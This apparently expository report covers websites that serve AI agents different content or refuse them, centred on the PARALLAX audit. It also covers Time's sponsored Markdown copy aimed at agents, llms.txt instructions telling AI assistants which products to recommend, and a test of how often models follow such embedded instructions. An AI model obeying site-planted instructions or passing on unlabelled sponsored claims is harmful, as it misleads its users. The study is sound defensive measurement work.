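Suppose a page has a ten-word headline that changes on every visit, and the agent's copy also contains a 40-word recommendation. The agent's copy has 50 words that the browser copies lack. The two browser copies each have ten words that the other lacks, so the turnover is ten and the excess is 40.

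On a page of 3,000 words, the same recommendation would produce a displacement of only about 0.02, too small to flag. Excess also covers text that people would not see on the screen, such as HTML comments, image descriptions, invisible characters and passages that the page's styling hides. Excess can't detect a change if the site has only removed text, so PARALLAX uses both measures and flags a page if either exceeds its threshold.

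### Setting thresholds with the control fetch

The control fetch shows how high the thresholds have to be. PARALLAX calculates displacement and excess for the control as if it were another agent. Because the control fetch comes at a random point in the window, its scores should follow the same distribution as those of any name that the site treats like Chrome. If one of the control's scores exceeds a threshold, that is a false alarm.

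Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that the control would flag at most 1% of sites. They used higher thresholds for more volatile pages when the control results required it, and set minimum values so that trivial differences on very stable pages would not count. They fitted the thresholds on half of the sites and tested them on the other half. The control then flagged 0.9% of sites.

In the main sweep, the displacement threshold stayed at its minimum of 0.05 because the subtraction had already removed most of the noise. The excess threshold started at 8 words and rose to 16 on volatile pages in one half of the data.

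Two further checks support the calibration. Fetching pages under Firefox's name, which belongs to a browser but differs from Chrome's as much as an agent's does, led to flags on only 1.3% of sites. Chen and colleagues also fetched every flagged page again four to five days later. About 90% of the alterations found under AI names recurred, while differences recurred on only 5 of the 41 pages that the control had flagged.

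The 1% limit applies to each client separately. A site has 15 chances to trigger a false alarm, so an auditor who counts a site as cloaking when PARALLAX flags it for any one client should expect a false-alarm rate above 1%.

### The test with planted changes

The method must also catch real cloaking, as well as keep false alarms low. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does, using 1,480 pages on their own server. They took 40 real articles and made 37 versions of each, one unaltered and 36 with a change served only to requests using an AI agent's name. Every page had a rotating headline and a time stamp, so the method had some ordinary variation to filter out.

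PARALLAX found 97% of the planted changes. It did not flag any unaltered page or any name that did not belong to an AI client.

The 97% detection rate depends heavily on the mix of changes. Of the 36 altered versions, 30 added text, three replaced text and three removed it. PARALLAX detected only 42% of the changes that removed about a tenth of the article. If every altered page counts equally, these small cuts make up about 3% of the test but more than half of the misses. Small omissions matter because a site could mislead an agent by leaving out a single warning or an unfavourable review.

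The test was also easy for the part of PARALLAX that recognises agent-directed text, because it searches for typical phrases, such as instructions to an assistant, and the planted text used the same kinds of phrases. On real websites, Chen and colleagues found four sites with text for AI systems that browsers did not get. The phrase list missed three of them, which the researchers found by reading the added text themselves.

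The table shows the results of removing parts of the method and setting the thresholds again. The first two columns of figures are shares of real sites, and the last is the share of planted changes found.

| Method | Control flagged | AI names flagged | Planted changes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.9% | 3.2–4.6% | 97.0% |
| Displacement only | 0.3% | 2.2–3.3% | 25.0% |
| Excess only | 0.7% | 2.7–4.0% | 89.4% |
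| One browser copy instead of two | 0.7% | 2.8–4.4% | 77.4% |
| No subtraction of page variation | 1.0% | 3.0–4.6% | 77.4% |
| False-alarm limit of 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.8–4.1% | 70.1% |
| Any difference in text | 7.2% | 7.7–8.9% | 100% |

The last row shows the plain comparison an auditor might try first, between one copy requested as an agent and one as Chrome, with no allowance for variation. It flagged 7.2% of sites for the control, where there was nothing to find, and 7.7% to 8.9% for AI names. An auditor could not tell from these results which sites had treated the agent differently and which had merely changed. The test also flagged all the planted changes, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the rotating headline alone would have triggered it.

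Using one browser copy or leaving out the subtraction lowered the share of planted changes found from 97% to 77%. On real sites, though, both simpler methods flagged nearly as many pages requested under AI names as the full method did, probably because most of the alterations there were large enough for any calibrated method to detect. If so, the second browser copy and the subtraction matter mainly for an auditor looking for subtle changes.

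### Finding out what caused a refusal

A site may refuse a request that gives an agent's name for reasons other than the name. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, mistakenly attributed such refusals to the name while investigating *Time* magazine's website. The site sends many AI clients a Markdown version of its articles, sometimes with advertisements. Lane first sent requests with curl, a command-line tool. The site refused those that used the names GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, and Lane concluded that *Time* was blocking training crawlers and on-demand fetchers while selling advertising to AI search crawlers.

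Lane then sent the same names from a Python program, and the site gave all three the Markdown page. Changing the headers and the HTTP version made no difference, which left the TLS handshake as the likely cause. But curl got through when it used Chrome's name, so the site apparently refused curl's handshake only when it came with a bot's name. "I was measuring curl," Lane wrote, and advised auditors to repeat every test with a second, unrelated program.

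Lane also reported that *Time* served the ordinary page to "Google-Extended", which Lane described as Google's training crawler. According to Google documentation that PPC Land quotes, Google-Extended is only a keyword for robots.txt, and no Google crawler sends it as a User-Agent string. The request therefore did not test how *Time* responds to a real Google crawler.

PARALLAX varies the name, the software and the network independently to try to separate the possible causes. Invernizzi and colleagues had done some of this with their 11 client profiles, but their Googlebot profiles changed name and network together. On a sample of 2,000 sites, Chen and colleagues repeated the requests from a home connection and an Australian data centre. From the university, they also used a headless browser, which runs without a visible window, and a full copy of Chromium, both with only four of the bot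 names: ChatGPT-User, Perplexity-User, GPTBot and Googlebot.

They compared every combination with the one closest to a person's visit: full Chromium, under Chrome's name, on the university network. They then fitted a statistical model to the refusals:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = site + provider + name + software + network,

where p is the probability that the site refuses the request. The site term allows for some sites refusing more visitors than others. The provider term does the same for companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which enforce most refusals on the sites' behalf. The last three terms estimate how much each signal adds. The table gives the average effects in percentage points.

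| Change | Effect on the chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| An AI client's name instead of Chrome's | +8.3 to +18.1 |
| An unknown bot's name instead of Chrome's | +3.0 |
| A simple program instead of full Chromium | +3.3 |
| A headless browser instead of full Chromium | +4.4 |
| A home connection instead of the university's | −3.3 |

The name therefore had the largest effect, but the software can matter more than the averages show. Of the 1,028 sites that every combination of name and software reached, 10.4% refused a simple program calling itself Chrome, and 19.3% refused a full browser calling itself ChatGPT-User. Once a client gave an AI name, changing its software moved the refusal rate by at most six percentage points, because most sites that refused the name did so regardless of the software.

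Chen and colleagues also calculated that 61% of the refusals the simple program received under AI names from the university, and 69% of those from the home connection, would have disappeared if it had identified itself as Chrome. The rest would have happened under either name, so a plain access test would have wrongly counted them as caused by the AI name.

The model has no term for combinations of signals. If a site refuses a bot's name only when it comes with a suspicious handshake, as *Time* apparently did, the model attributes the refusal partly to the name and partly to the software. The main sweep also gives every name Chrome's handshake. This isolates the effect of the name, but the real GPTBot, for example, may never send a handshake like Chrome's, and some sites may have refused requests because of the mismatch.

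A small comparison with a real agent suggests that many sites were blocking unproven claims to be that agent more than the agent itself. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's own fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it, and it obtained 77% of them. The real fetcher differed from the imitation in both its address and its software, so the comparison can't show which difference led the sites to serve it.

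### Fetching under another company's name

Sites have good reason to distrust a crawler name they haven't verified. GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* describes automated scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers while looking for passwords and access keys on badly configured servers. Requests under six of those names came from the same 824 addresses, none of which appeared in the vendors' published lists. According to PPC Land, the fake ClaudeBot string was identical to the real one.

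Ten of the 18 requests in a PARALLAX window also carry the name of another organisation's bot. A site that checks only the name and the address can't distinguish this audit from the scanners. Checking which files are requested would help, since PARALLAX requests ordinary pages and robots.txt, while the scanners under those six names requested credential files and never robots.txt. A site owner who doesn't check this may blame Anthropic or OpenAI for the traffic.

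Chen and colleagues defend the practice as established in cloaking research and say they limit their own use of it. They never send requests from a vendor's addresses, log in or solve a CAPTCHA. They request at most three pages per site that robots.txt forbids, and only to learn whether the site enforces the rule. They plan to notify the affected sites and agent operators at least 90 days before releasing the data.

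They do not identify the requests as research, because sites might then treat them differently. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did include a contact address when they collected robots.txt files, but they were not impersonating anyone at that stage.

An audit can also cost third parties money. Each time Lane requested a *Time* page that had an advertisement, the ad carried a new identifier, which Lane took to be the code for counting and billing views. If so, a window that requests such a page under several AI names would register several ad views that no agent's user had prompted.

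### What the comparison misses

PARALLAX is practical for an occasional audit. Its main sweep made 354,204 requests for 19,678 pages and took about two hours on one 16-core machine, because it worked on thousands of sites at once. Continuous monitoring is less practical because each page needs at least 18 requests.

PARALLAX compares only text, so it would not detect a swapped product photograph or a changed link destination. It can also miss a changed price in the text, so an agent comparing prices could be misled. On a 500-word page, changing one number affects five of the 496 five-word sequences, which gives a displacement of about 0.02. Excess may also miss the change, because PARALLAX ignores a new sentence if most of its three-word sequences appear in a browser copy.

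The main sweep covers only the HTML the server first sends, so it also misses changes a script makes later in the browser. Chen and colleagues used real browsers on only part of their sample. They also left out login, shopping cart and search pages, where a browsing agent might do much of its work.

A site that wanted to hide from auditors could recognise the audit because the same network address gives 15 different names within two minutes, which no ordinary visitor does. It could then send every name the same harmless page. Refusals were about as common near the end of the two-minute window (20.7%) as near the beginning (20.5%), so sites did not seem to become more likely to detect the audit as the requests went on. But this check covers only refusals, so it would miss a site that withheld its altered page.

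The hardest case is a site that alters pages only for verified agents. An outside auditor can't imitate those agents. A vendor such as OpenAI could send the agent's requests from its own published addresses, but it would have trouble getting the browser copy. If it sent the Chrome request from the same addresses, the site could recognise OpenAI and alter that copy too. If it used another network, the two requests would differ in network as well as name.

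Signed requests could solve this problem because a signature does not depend on the address. The vendor could use an ordinary connection to send some requests with the agent's name and signature and others as a plain browser. Chen and colleagues list a test with signed requests as future work.

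## How often do websites serve agents something different?

In October 2026, about one in five popular websites refused requests that gave an AI agent's name, and fewer than one in twenty sent back a changed page. These figures come from Chen and colleagues' PARALLAX sweep, which started with the top 10,000 domains on Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. Only 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome, because many of the others were technical addresses with no pages for people, and some refused Chrome as well. The researchers then merged domains that belonged to one site, such as the 137 national domains of a single search engine, and dropped sites where a Chrome fetch failed, which left 4,705 sites.

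PARALLAX requested each site's home page and up to two pages linked from it. A site counts as refusing or altering if it did so on any of these pages. The table gives the share of sites for some of the names.

| Name in the request | Refused | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (on-demand fetcher) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Perplexity-User (on-demand fetcher) | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude-User (on-demand fetcher) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
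| ClaudeBot (training crawler) | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| GPTBot (training crawler) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| python-requests (programming tool) | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Chrome (control fetch) | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Hardly any site refused Firefox, so sites were reacting to particular names in the User-Agent string, not to any change in it. They refused ChatGPT-User about as often as they refused a false Googlebot and a common programming tool. They refused the invented bot, whose name could not have been on any list, far less often. Most refusals therefore seem to come from lists of well-known automated clients, which now include AI agents.

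Some sites send a shorter or different page to any client that doesn't identify itself as a browser, so much of the alteration isn't specific to AI either. The invented bot received an altered page from 2.9% of sites, which leaves only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of alteration specific to AI names. Most of that difference is added text or prerendered pages.

Refusals were less common from other networks. ChatGPT-User was refused by 16.0% of sites from a home connection and 11.9% from an Australian data centre. Those tests covered only home pages, so each site had fewer chances to refuse, which may explain some of the drop. A second sweep from the university four to five days later found nearly the same rates on the 3,889 sites that PARALLAX could measure both times.

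Less popular sites distinguished more sharply between training crawlers and on-demand fetchers. Chen and colleagues also sampled 6,000 domains ranked between 10,000 and one million and got usable results from 2,047 sites. Of these, 19.7% to 22.1% refused each training crawler, but only 7.8% to 10.9% refused each on-demand fetcher. An agent fetching a page to answer a user's question is therefore less likely to be refused by a small site than by a famous one.

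### Who refuses the agents

Cloudflare and Akamai handled traffic for 49% of the 4,705 sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI names. Most of those refusals used the provider's own block or challenge page.

Akamai and Cloudflare appear to follow different rules. Among sites behind Akamai, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the invented bot, which suggests that the rules target automated visitors in general. Among sites behind Cloudflare, the figures were 27% and 0.9%, which suggests that the rules block AI bots by name. In the less popular sample, 25% of Cloudflare's sites refused GPTBot but only 9% refused ChatGPT-User. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to a default rule against training crawlers. If they are right, Cloudflare can change what AI systems can read on thousands of sites by changing a default.

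Altogether, 1,522 sites (32%) refused at least one of the eight AI names. Of these, 726 refused all eight, 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only on-demand fetchers. Travel sites refused on-demand fetchers most often (36.9%, though there were only 83 such sites), followed by online shops (29.3%). Software and documentation sites refused them least often (11.5%). An agent comparing flights or prices will meet more refusals than one looking up a programming question.

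Sites rarely announce these refusals. For on-demand fetchers, 88% of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid the fetcher. Conversely, 62% of the sites that did forbid a fetcher in robots.txt served it anyway. Anyone who infers access from robots.txt will misclassify both groups of sites.

In an earlier test of two of Anthropic's user-agent names, Liu and colleagues found that about 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively blocked AI bots. Only 2% of the blocking sites declared the block with a matching rule in robots.txt. PARALLAX's rate for ClaudeBot is about twice as high, but this does not show that blocking has doubled, because PARALLAX tried more pages per site and counted timeouts as refusals. Sites can also now recognise a false ClaudeBot by its IP address, which they could not do during the earlier test.

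*Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten of DataDome's automated test visitors. About 35% stopped at least one, close to the 32% of sites in PARALLAX's sweep that refused at least one AI name. DataDome sells bot protection and used its own set of visitors, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Some large companies refused agents openly that autumn. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed they kept agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Yelp said it admitted only agents that paid for its data. PARALLAX would have missed many such refusals because it skipped login,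 search and shopping cart pages.

### What Anthropic's real fetcher received

Chen and colleagues were refused access to 180 pages when they imitated Claude-User. Anthropic's real fetcher obtained 77% of those pages. The researchers confirmed on their own server that the real fetcher used the same name as their imitation and connected from an address on Anthropic's published list.

The fetcher skipped another 14% of the pages because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. The remaining 7% or so presumably ended in errors. The fetcher received 90% of the refused pages behind Akamai and 80% of those behind Cloudflare.

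The refusal rates are therefore upper bounds for a verified agent. Although 17.7% of sites refused the imitation, only about 4% of all sites would also have left Anthropic's fetcher without a page if the 180 pages are typical, mostly because the fetcher itself declined to retrieve it. The fetcher also missed 5% of 60 pages that had served the imitation, so its overall failure rate may be a few points higher. Chen and colleagues tested only one vendor's fetcher, and a site may well trust Anthropic but not a smaller company.

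The alteration rates are instead biased low, because PARALLAX can't detect pages that a site alters only for verified agents. It also can't show what the sites that refused the imitation would have served the real agent. Chen and colleagues therefore call their alteration rates lower bounds on cloaking against verified agents. But the rates could also be too high, because a site might serve a decoy to a suspected impostor and the true page to the real agent.

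Like the imitation, most agents give sites no way to verify them beyond their name. CMOtech Asia reports that D3 Research found this for 95.8% of 2,175 known agents. The rates in the table are probably closer to what these agents encounter. In autumn 2026, agents were only starting to use signatures that let sites verify them. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month.

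On one new website, 81.8% of the requests that claimed to come from AI assistants were fake (Forrester, 2026, *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*). A new site with few real visitors may receive an unusually high share of fake requests.

### Four sites with text for agents only

Chen and colleagues found four sites, about one in 1,200, that gave AI clients but not browsers text written for or aimed at AI systems. Three look harmless: two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers to its documentation. The fourth, a news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored copy, which Chen and colleagues call the clearest case of agent-targeted cloaking they saw.

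Finding these four took a lot of sorting, as simple arithmetic shows. The control fetch, where there was nothing to find, still led PARALLAX to flag 0.9% of sites:

0.009 × 4,705 ≈ 42 sites.

For any one user-agent name that sites treat like a browser, an auditor should expect about 42 false flags against four real cases of agent-directed text. The false-alarm rate is below 1%, but that is still about ten times the rate of agent-directed text. Even if sites differed in no other way, only 4 of 46 flags, or 9%, would be right. In practice, many sites also show agents different content for innocent reasons. PARALLAX flagged about 216 sites for ChatGPT-User, so at most 2% of those flags could have led to one of the four real cases.

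Fetching flagged pages again removes most of the false flags, but the auditor would have missed a real case that way, because only three of the four sites showed their text to agents in both later rounds.

A person still has to check the remaining text. Chen and colleagues first used a small language model to sort the added text, and it marked 177 sites as having text written for AI, sponsored text or instructions. On most of these sites, the marked text was a block notice or a request to sign in. The researchers then read the marked passages themselves, along with any others that mentioned AI or sponsorship, and were left with four sites.

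This review could easily miss a plain lie. SPLX's false biography of Zerphina Quortane did not address an AI system or mention a sponsor. If one of the 4,705 sites had served a similar page, PARALLAX might have flagged it, but the researchers might have counted it as an ordinary substitution. The four cases therefore don't establish how many popular sites deceive agents.

In August 2026, a developer using the name Zulwatha published *I Measured What 300 Websites Actually Serve to AI Agents*, with a program called content-parity. The study compared signed and unsigned requests, which PARALLAX did not do. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, it found a few pages that also had a Markdown version and one piece of hidden text. If agent-only text appears on 4 in 4,705 sites, a random sample of 300 has less than a one-in-four chance of including any such site. The study's results are therefore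 consistent with those of the larger sweep, but its sample is too small to test them.

### *Time*'s advertisements for AI agents

*Time* was the publisher with the sponsored copy. It began converting its web pages to Markdown in June 2026 and started placing advertisements in those versions on 28 July. The magazine sells the advertisements with Mobian, an advertising technology company. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, a professional association.

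According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, to produce an ad with *Time*, Mobian turns an advertiser's brief into a list of questions and answers, which the advertiser approves. After the ad appears, Mobian asks AI search engines the same questions and tracks how visible the brand is in their answers and how favourable and accurate those answers are. *Time* places one ad per page and charges a premium, but has not disclosed its prices.

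Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, told Digiday that influencing an agent may matter more than influencing a person, because changing what ChatGPT says about a brand could reach all of its users. According to Marketing Brew, *Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, gave another reason, citing data from Ally showing that people who reach the bank through AI tools are more likely to become customers.

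Digiday described the business but not how the pages reached the agents. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, tested this by sending requests from one machine and changing only the User-Agent string. Requests identifying themselves as Chrome, Safari and Googlebot returned the same article as 303 kilobytes of HTML, while those identifying themselves as ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and OAI-SearchBot returned 13 kilobytes of Markdown.

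That article had no advertisement, but *Time*'s list of the best inventions of 2025 did. Its Markdown version included questions such as "Which banks offer early direct deposit?", with answers in Ally's marketing language. The business section had a similar ad from the Project Management Institute, which claimed that certified project managers earn 16% more. Schmalbach found neither ad on the pages people see. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, repeated the test and got the same result.

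Schmalbach also reported that *Time* blocked GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and concluded that the magazine was choosing which bots to admit. Schmalbach's testing software probably caused the refusals. Lane had made the same mistake and corrected it two days earlier. In October, PARALLAX requested three pages under each of eight AI names and received the agent version every time.

Lane found ads between the headline and the article on about a quarter of the Markdown pages, where they made up 41% to 70% of the file. The ads' answers named the advertiser first and described competitors vaguely, and tables with a "Source" column made the advertiser's claims look like cited facts. Lane also found that *Time*'s llms.txt file disallowed Anthropic, although the server was sending Anthropic's agents both the pages and the ads.

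Each ad begins with the words "Sponsored content". Lane objects that the label may not stay with the text. Many AI systems split a page into passages and retrieve only those that match a question. A passage from the middle of the ad would contain Ally's claims under *Time*'s name, with no sign that Ally had paid for them.

Perplexity, which has a licensing agreement with *Time*, blocked the ads within two weeks of Digiday's first report. The company warned that publishers who use such ads risk a lower trust score in its search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'*. Perplexity did not say how it had blocked the ads or what it counted as deceptive. Goodhart replied that models need accurate, current facts about brands and can decide for themselves whether to use them.

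Howard answered the charge in *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), a Media Copilot podcast interview. Howard said *Time* had shown Perplexity the two versions of a page side by side and had not changed its position. Howard called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give information to an AI crawler. That is a fair description for the crawler, since the ad is labelled and easy to read, but the format is much less transparent to the user, because the label may not appear in the answer and the linked page does not contain the ad.

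Nobody has published good evidence that the ads work. Howard argued that AI systems must be storing what they read, because AI tools visited some articles more often than they cited them. A simpler explanation is that *Time*'s citation count is incomplete, since a publisher can't see every answer a chatbot gives. The idea is spreading anyway. The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026) features Oasy, a startup that wants to offer such advertising to every publisher.

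### Instructions in Markdown versions and llms.txt

Websites send most text written for AI systems to any client that requests the page. Chen and colleagues found 77 sites whose pages contained typical agent-directed phrases when an AI client requested them, and 76 of these sent browsers the same text. An auditor looking for such phrases would therefore find nearly all of them without comparing the agent and browser versions of a page.

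Nineteen sites addressed AI systems in the Markdown version of their pages, which any client can request, usually to point them to llms.txt or to explain that the version was for them. Two documentation sites among them told agents to trust the page over what they remembered from training, and one company's site told AI assistants how to describe the company and which categories not to put it in.

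Instructions for AI systems are more common in llms.txt. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a web page, 1,144 (17%) had the file. On about 70 sites, it included instructions on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which products to recommend when a user hadn't asked for a particular brand.

The 17% figure applies only to popular sites. A September 2026 veda.ng census of 50,000 domains found the file on fewer than 7%, and fewer than 3% returned Markdown on request. Common Crawl, which archives the web, cites an estimate by the search analytics company Sistrix that under 0.005% of all websites have the file.

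### Whether the differences change the answers

A changed page may not matter if the agent gives its user the same answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on 331 pages that sites had altered and 38 that they had refused to serve. They had six language models summarise each page and describe what the site offered, using the agent's copy and two copies fetched as a browser. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information.

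Two browser copies can also lead to different answers, because pages change and models pick out different details. This happened on up to 25% of pages. Chen and colleagues subtracted it:

effect = (answers that change between agent and browser copies) − (answers that change between two browser copies).

If 80% of answers changed in the first comparison and 15% in the second, the effect would be 65 percentage points. The ranges below cover the six models.

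| What the site did | Effect on answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Refused the page | 83 to 100 |
| Removed part of it | 61 to 78 |
| Substituted other content | 31 to 60 |

The effect of a refusal is less alarming than its size suggests, because the models had only the block page to work from, and an honest statement that the page was unavailable would count as a material change. A real agent might also try another source. In a separate Vercel experiment, neither of the two clients tested could retrieve a planted answer from a page that returned a 403 error. By contrast, an agent that reads a shortened page has no error message to report, so its user may never learn that anything is missing.

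A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons and also found an effect for every kind of change and every model. This judge was not fully independent, because it was a model that had also written some of the answers. The six models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Better models might more often notice that a page is incomplete, but they still couldn't report the missing text.

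The instructions in llms.txt had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues took 66 of them and wrote 118 questions whose answers the instructions might change. The models answered each question using the site's home page and the part of its llms.txt file around the instruction, with the instruction either left in or removed. On average, 56.9% of answers were in line with the instruction when it was left in, compared with 50.0% when it was removed. The second figure is probably so high because a company's home page already promotes the same things as its instructions.

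Warning the models that retrieved text was untrusted made them follow fewer instructions overall, but it also lowered the figure for answers written without the instruction. The difference between the two stayed almost the same, at 6.7 points with the warning and 6.9 without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that an AI search engine should tell its user about a site's instructions instead of relying on the model to ignore them.

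## Where do these methods fail when an agent works in a live session?

The methods described so far mostly fetch a page with a clean program or browser, without logging in, and then leave. A browsing agent may spend several minutes on a site while logged in to its user's account. Suppose an agent working in its user's own copy of Chrome logs in to a hotel site, tries a few dates and reports that the cheapest room costs $140. The user suspects the site would have offered a person a cheaper one. Those methods can't confirm or rule this out, although most of their failures have a partial remedy.

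### An ordinary name from a home address

User-agent rotation requires a separate user-agent string for the agent, but an agent such as Claude for Chrome sends the same string as its user's browser and connects from the same home IP address. Sending "Claude-User" instead would test how sites treat a different Anthropic product.

The site may still recognise the agent. Fayolle and colleagues recognised agents from the traits of single requests, and Wang and colleagues from typing and mouse movements. Rotation could therefore find nothing on a site that treats every such agent differently from human users.

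The remedy is to run the real agent and have a person visit the same pages with the same browser, computer and connection. This is slow, so an auditor will be tempted to replace the person, the agent or both with an automated browser. Studies of web crawlers show how much this substitution can distort the result.

### Automated stand-ins

In *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements*, Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2021) visited 25,000 popular sites with two set-ups of the same automated browser, one with default settings and one that hid the usual signs of automation. Both visited each site at the same time from a university, a home and a cloud network, and the team repeated the crawl three times. The default browser missed up to 19% of the advertising and tracking domains that the disguised one contacted. The choice of network made less difference. The team considered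 these gaps a lower bound on the gap between a crawler and a person, because the disguised browser was also automated.

The choice of tool also affects whether a site responds at all. In *Apophanies or Epiphanies?*, Ahmad, Dar and colleagues (2020) ran different crawling tools on about 900 popular sites and reported that successful page loads ranged from 77% to 93%. The 93% figure looks like an error, since the outcomes listed for that tool add up to about 115%. The next highest figure, 90%, came from a tool that couldn't record block pages. The other five tools loaded between 77% and 83% of pages, so the real difference between tools was probably much smaller.

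In *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing* (2020), Zeber, Bird and colleagues compared a crawler with about 52,000 Firefox users who had agreed to share their browsing data. On popular sites, the crawler's visits contacted a median of 11.6 outside domains, compared with 4.5 for people's visits. The median overlap between the two sets of domains was 20%. People and the crawler often opened different pages of a site, which may explain some of the gap.

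These three studies mostly counted outside domains and failed page loads, from which we can learn little about the text a visitor reads. *Beyond time delays* (Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues, 2024) compared the text itself. A browser extension saved news articles as 412 people in Germany saw them over 34,108 visits. A server then fetched each address again, usually soon after the reader had left the page. The article text differed by an average of 33.8% in the first of two rounds and 45.4% in the second, measured as the share of characters that would have to change to turn one copy into the other.

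Most articles either matched closely or differed almost completely, so the average mainly reflects articles that the server failed to get. According to Ulloa and colleagues, the most important cause of these failures was pages that require something of the reader, such as paywalls. Their server ran no scripts and had none of the readers' cookies, so a full browser might have done better, though it would still have lacked the readers' subscriptions.

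AI agents make choosing a stand-in even harder. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) sent two agents and four scripted crawlers to 2,000 popular sites and collected browsing data from 26 people on some of the same sites. On internal pages that people had also visited, sites refused the three crawlers that used Playwright, a common tool for controlling a browser, 3.9% to 7.2% of the time. They refused people at most 0.4% of the time and never refused the agents.

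An auditor who used a Playwright browser to represent the human user would therefore conclude that some sites treat agents better than people. Using it to represent the agent would record refusals that the agent never received. Most of the extra refusals disappeared when Sakib and colleagues replaced Playwright with Patchright, a version modified to hide automation.

The way a browser starts can change what a page's scripts do. In one comparison of 875 pages, scripts requested graphics hardware details on 1.3% of pages when the agent's browser started normally and on 44.8% when Playwright started it. Scripts from the same Google advertising servers ran in both cases but requested these details only under Playwright. The two setups also differed in whether they imitated human mouse movement, so the launch method may not explain the whole difference.

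### Pages that change after typing or clicking

Fetching a page can't trigger a change that depends on how the visitor types or moves the mouse. The hotel site might send everyone the same search form, track how each visitor fills it in, and set the prices on the next page accordingly. CrawlPhish's forced execution wouldn't help if the server set the prices.

Crawls can miss a lot when they don't interact with pages. Sakib and colleagues cite a study by Annamalai and colleagues in which an automated crawl missed browser fingerprinting on 45% of the sites where people had encountered it. Annamalai and colleagues attributed this to logins, bot detection and scripts that run only after the visitor interacts with the page.

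A site can also change how it treats a visitor during a visit. Among sites where the crawler recorded at least six pages, the ordinary Playwright browser was refused on 0.2% of first pages but 10.4% of the next five. The six-page minimum probably explains some of that rise, because a site that refuses the first page gives a crawler few links to follow, so it is less likely to reach six pages. But the two agents showed no rise on sites chosen by the same rule.

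A partial remedy is to give the real agent a complete task and then compare the pages it reached. A matching copy of each page is hard to get, because a person given the same task may follow other links. Sakib and colleagues partly solved this by sending a scripted browser to every address the agents had visited. The script opened each address in a fresh browser, typically 8 to 12 hours later for internal pages, without the agent's cookies or earlier steps. This works for a news article, but the address of a shopping basket would probably return an empty basket.

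A closer match would require a person to repeat the agent's clicks in the same order. The person would type and move the mouse differently, which is the difference the auditor wants to test.

Some evidence suggests that websites rarely refuse visitors because of their mouse movements. When Sakib and colleagues added simulated mouse movement and clicks to the Playwright browser, sites refused it barely less often on later pages, and removing the simulation from one of the agents didn't make sites refuse that agent more often. But they measured refusals and tracking, so they would have missed a site that responded to behaviour by changing a price or a paragraph.

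### Logins, baskets and personal prices

Once the agent has logged in, the page may depend on the user's past bookings, loyalty status and current basket. A clean browser gets a different page for legitimate reasons, and repeated clean fetches can't measure how much an account's page normally varies. PARALLAX skips such pages.

The variation is probably larger in ordinary browsing than in a crawl. Zeber and colleagues found that when the same person visited the same site on two consecutive days, the outside domains contacted overlapped by only 40% on average. For crawls a day apart, the overlap exceeded 80% on the vast majority of sites. People may have opened different pages on the two days, but the gap is large enough that thresholds set with a clean browser may not hold in a live session.

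Researchers who study personalisation handle this with matched accounts. The method appears in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, which Hannak and colleagues first published in 2013 and later extended. It works as follows:

1. Create an account for each value of the trait to be tested, plus a control twin, which duplicates one of them. To test the effect of gender, the team created accounts marked male, female and other, and a second female account.
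2. Give the accounts equal histories. Every account made the same 120 searches a day for 30 days, at the same moments and from neighbouring network addresses.
3. Compare the twins to measure the noise.
4. Compare the other accounts with the control twin. Attribute a difference to the trait only if it exceeds the noise.

One search could affect the results of the next. When the researchers searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, the second search returned shops in Hawaii. The effect faded after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. An agent can't pause that long between steps in a live session, and each page it sees may depend on several earlier steps.

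Hannak and colleagues also adapted the method to real people, whose histories they couldn't copy. They had 200 Google users and 100 Bing users send searches through a proxy, a computer that relays requests. Each time a person searched, two new accounts made the same search. They then calculated

personalisation = (how often the person's result differs from a new account's) − (how often the two new accounts' results differ).

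The difference was 11.7 percentage points for Google and 15.8 for Bing. In the experiments with artificial accounts, only being logged in and IP address location had a measurable effect. In 2014, Hannak and several collaborators applied the same approach to prices at online shops and travel sites.

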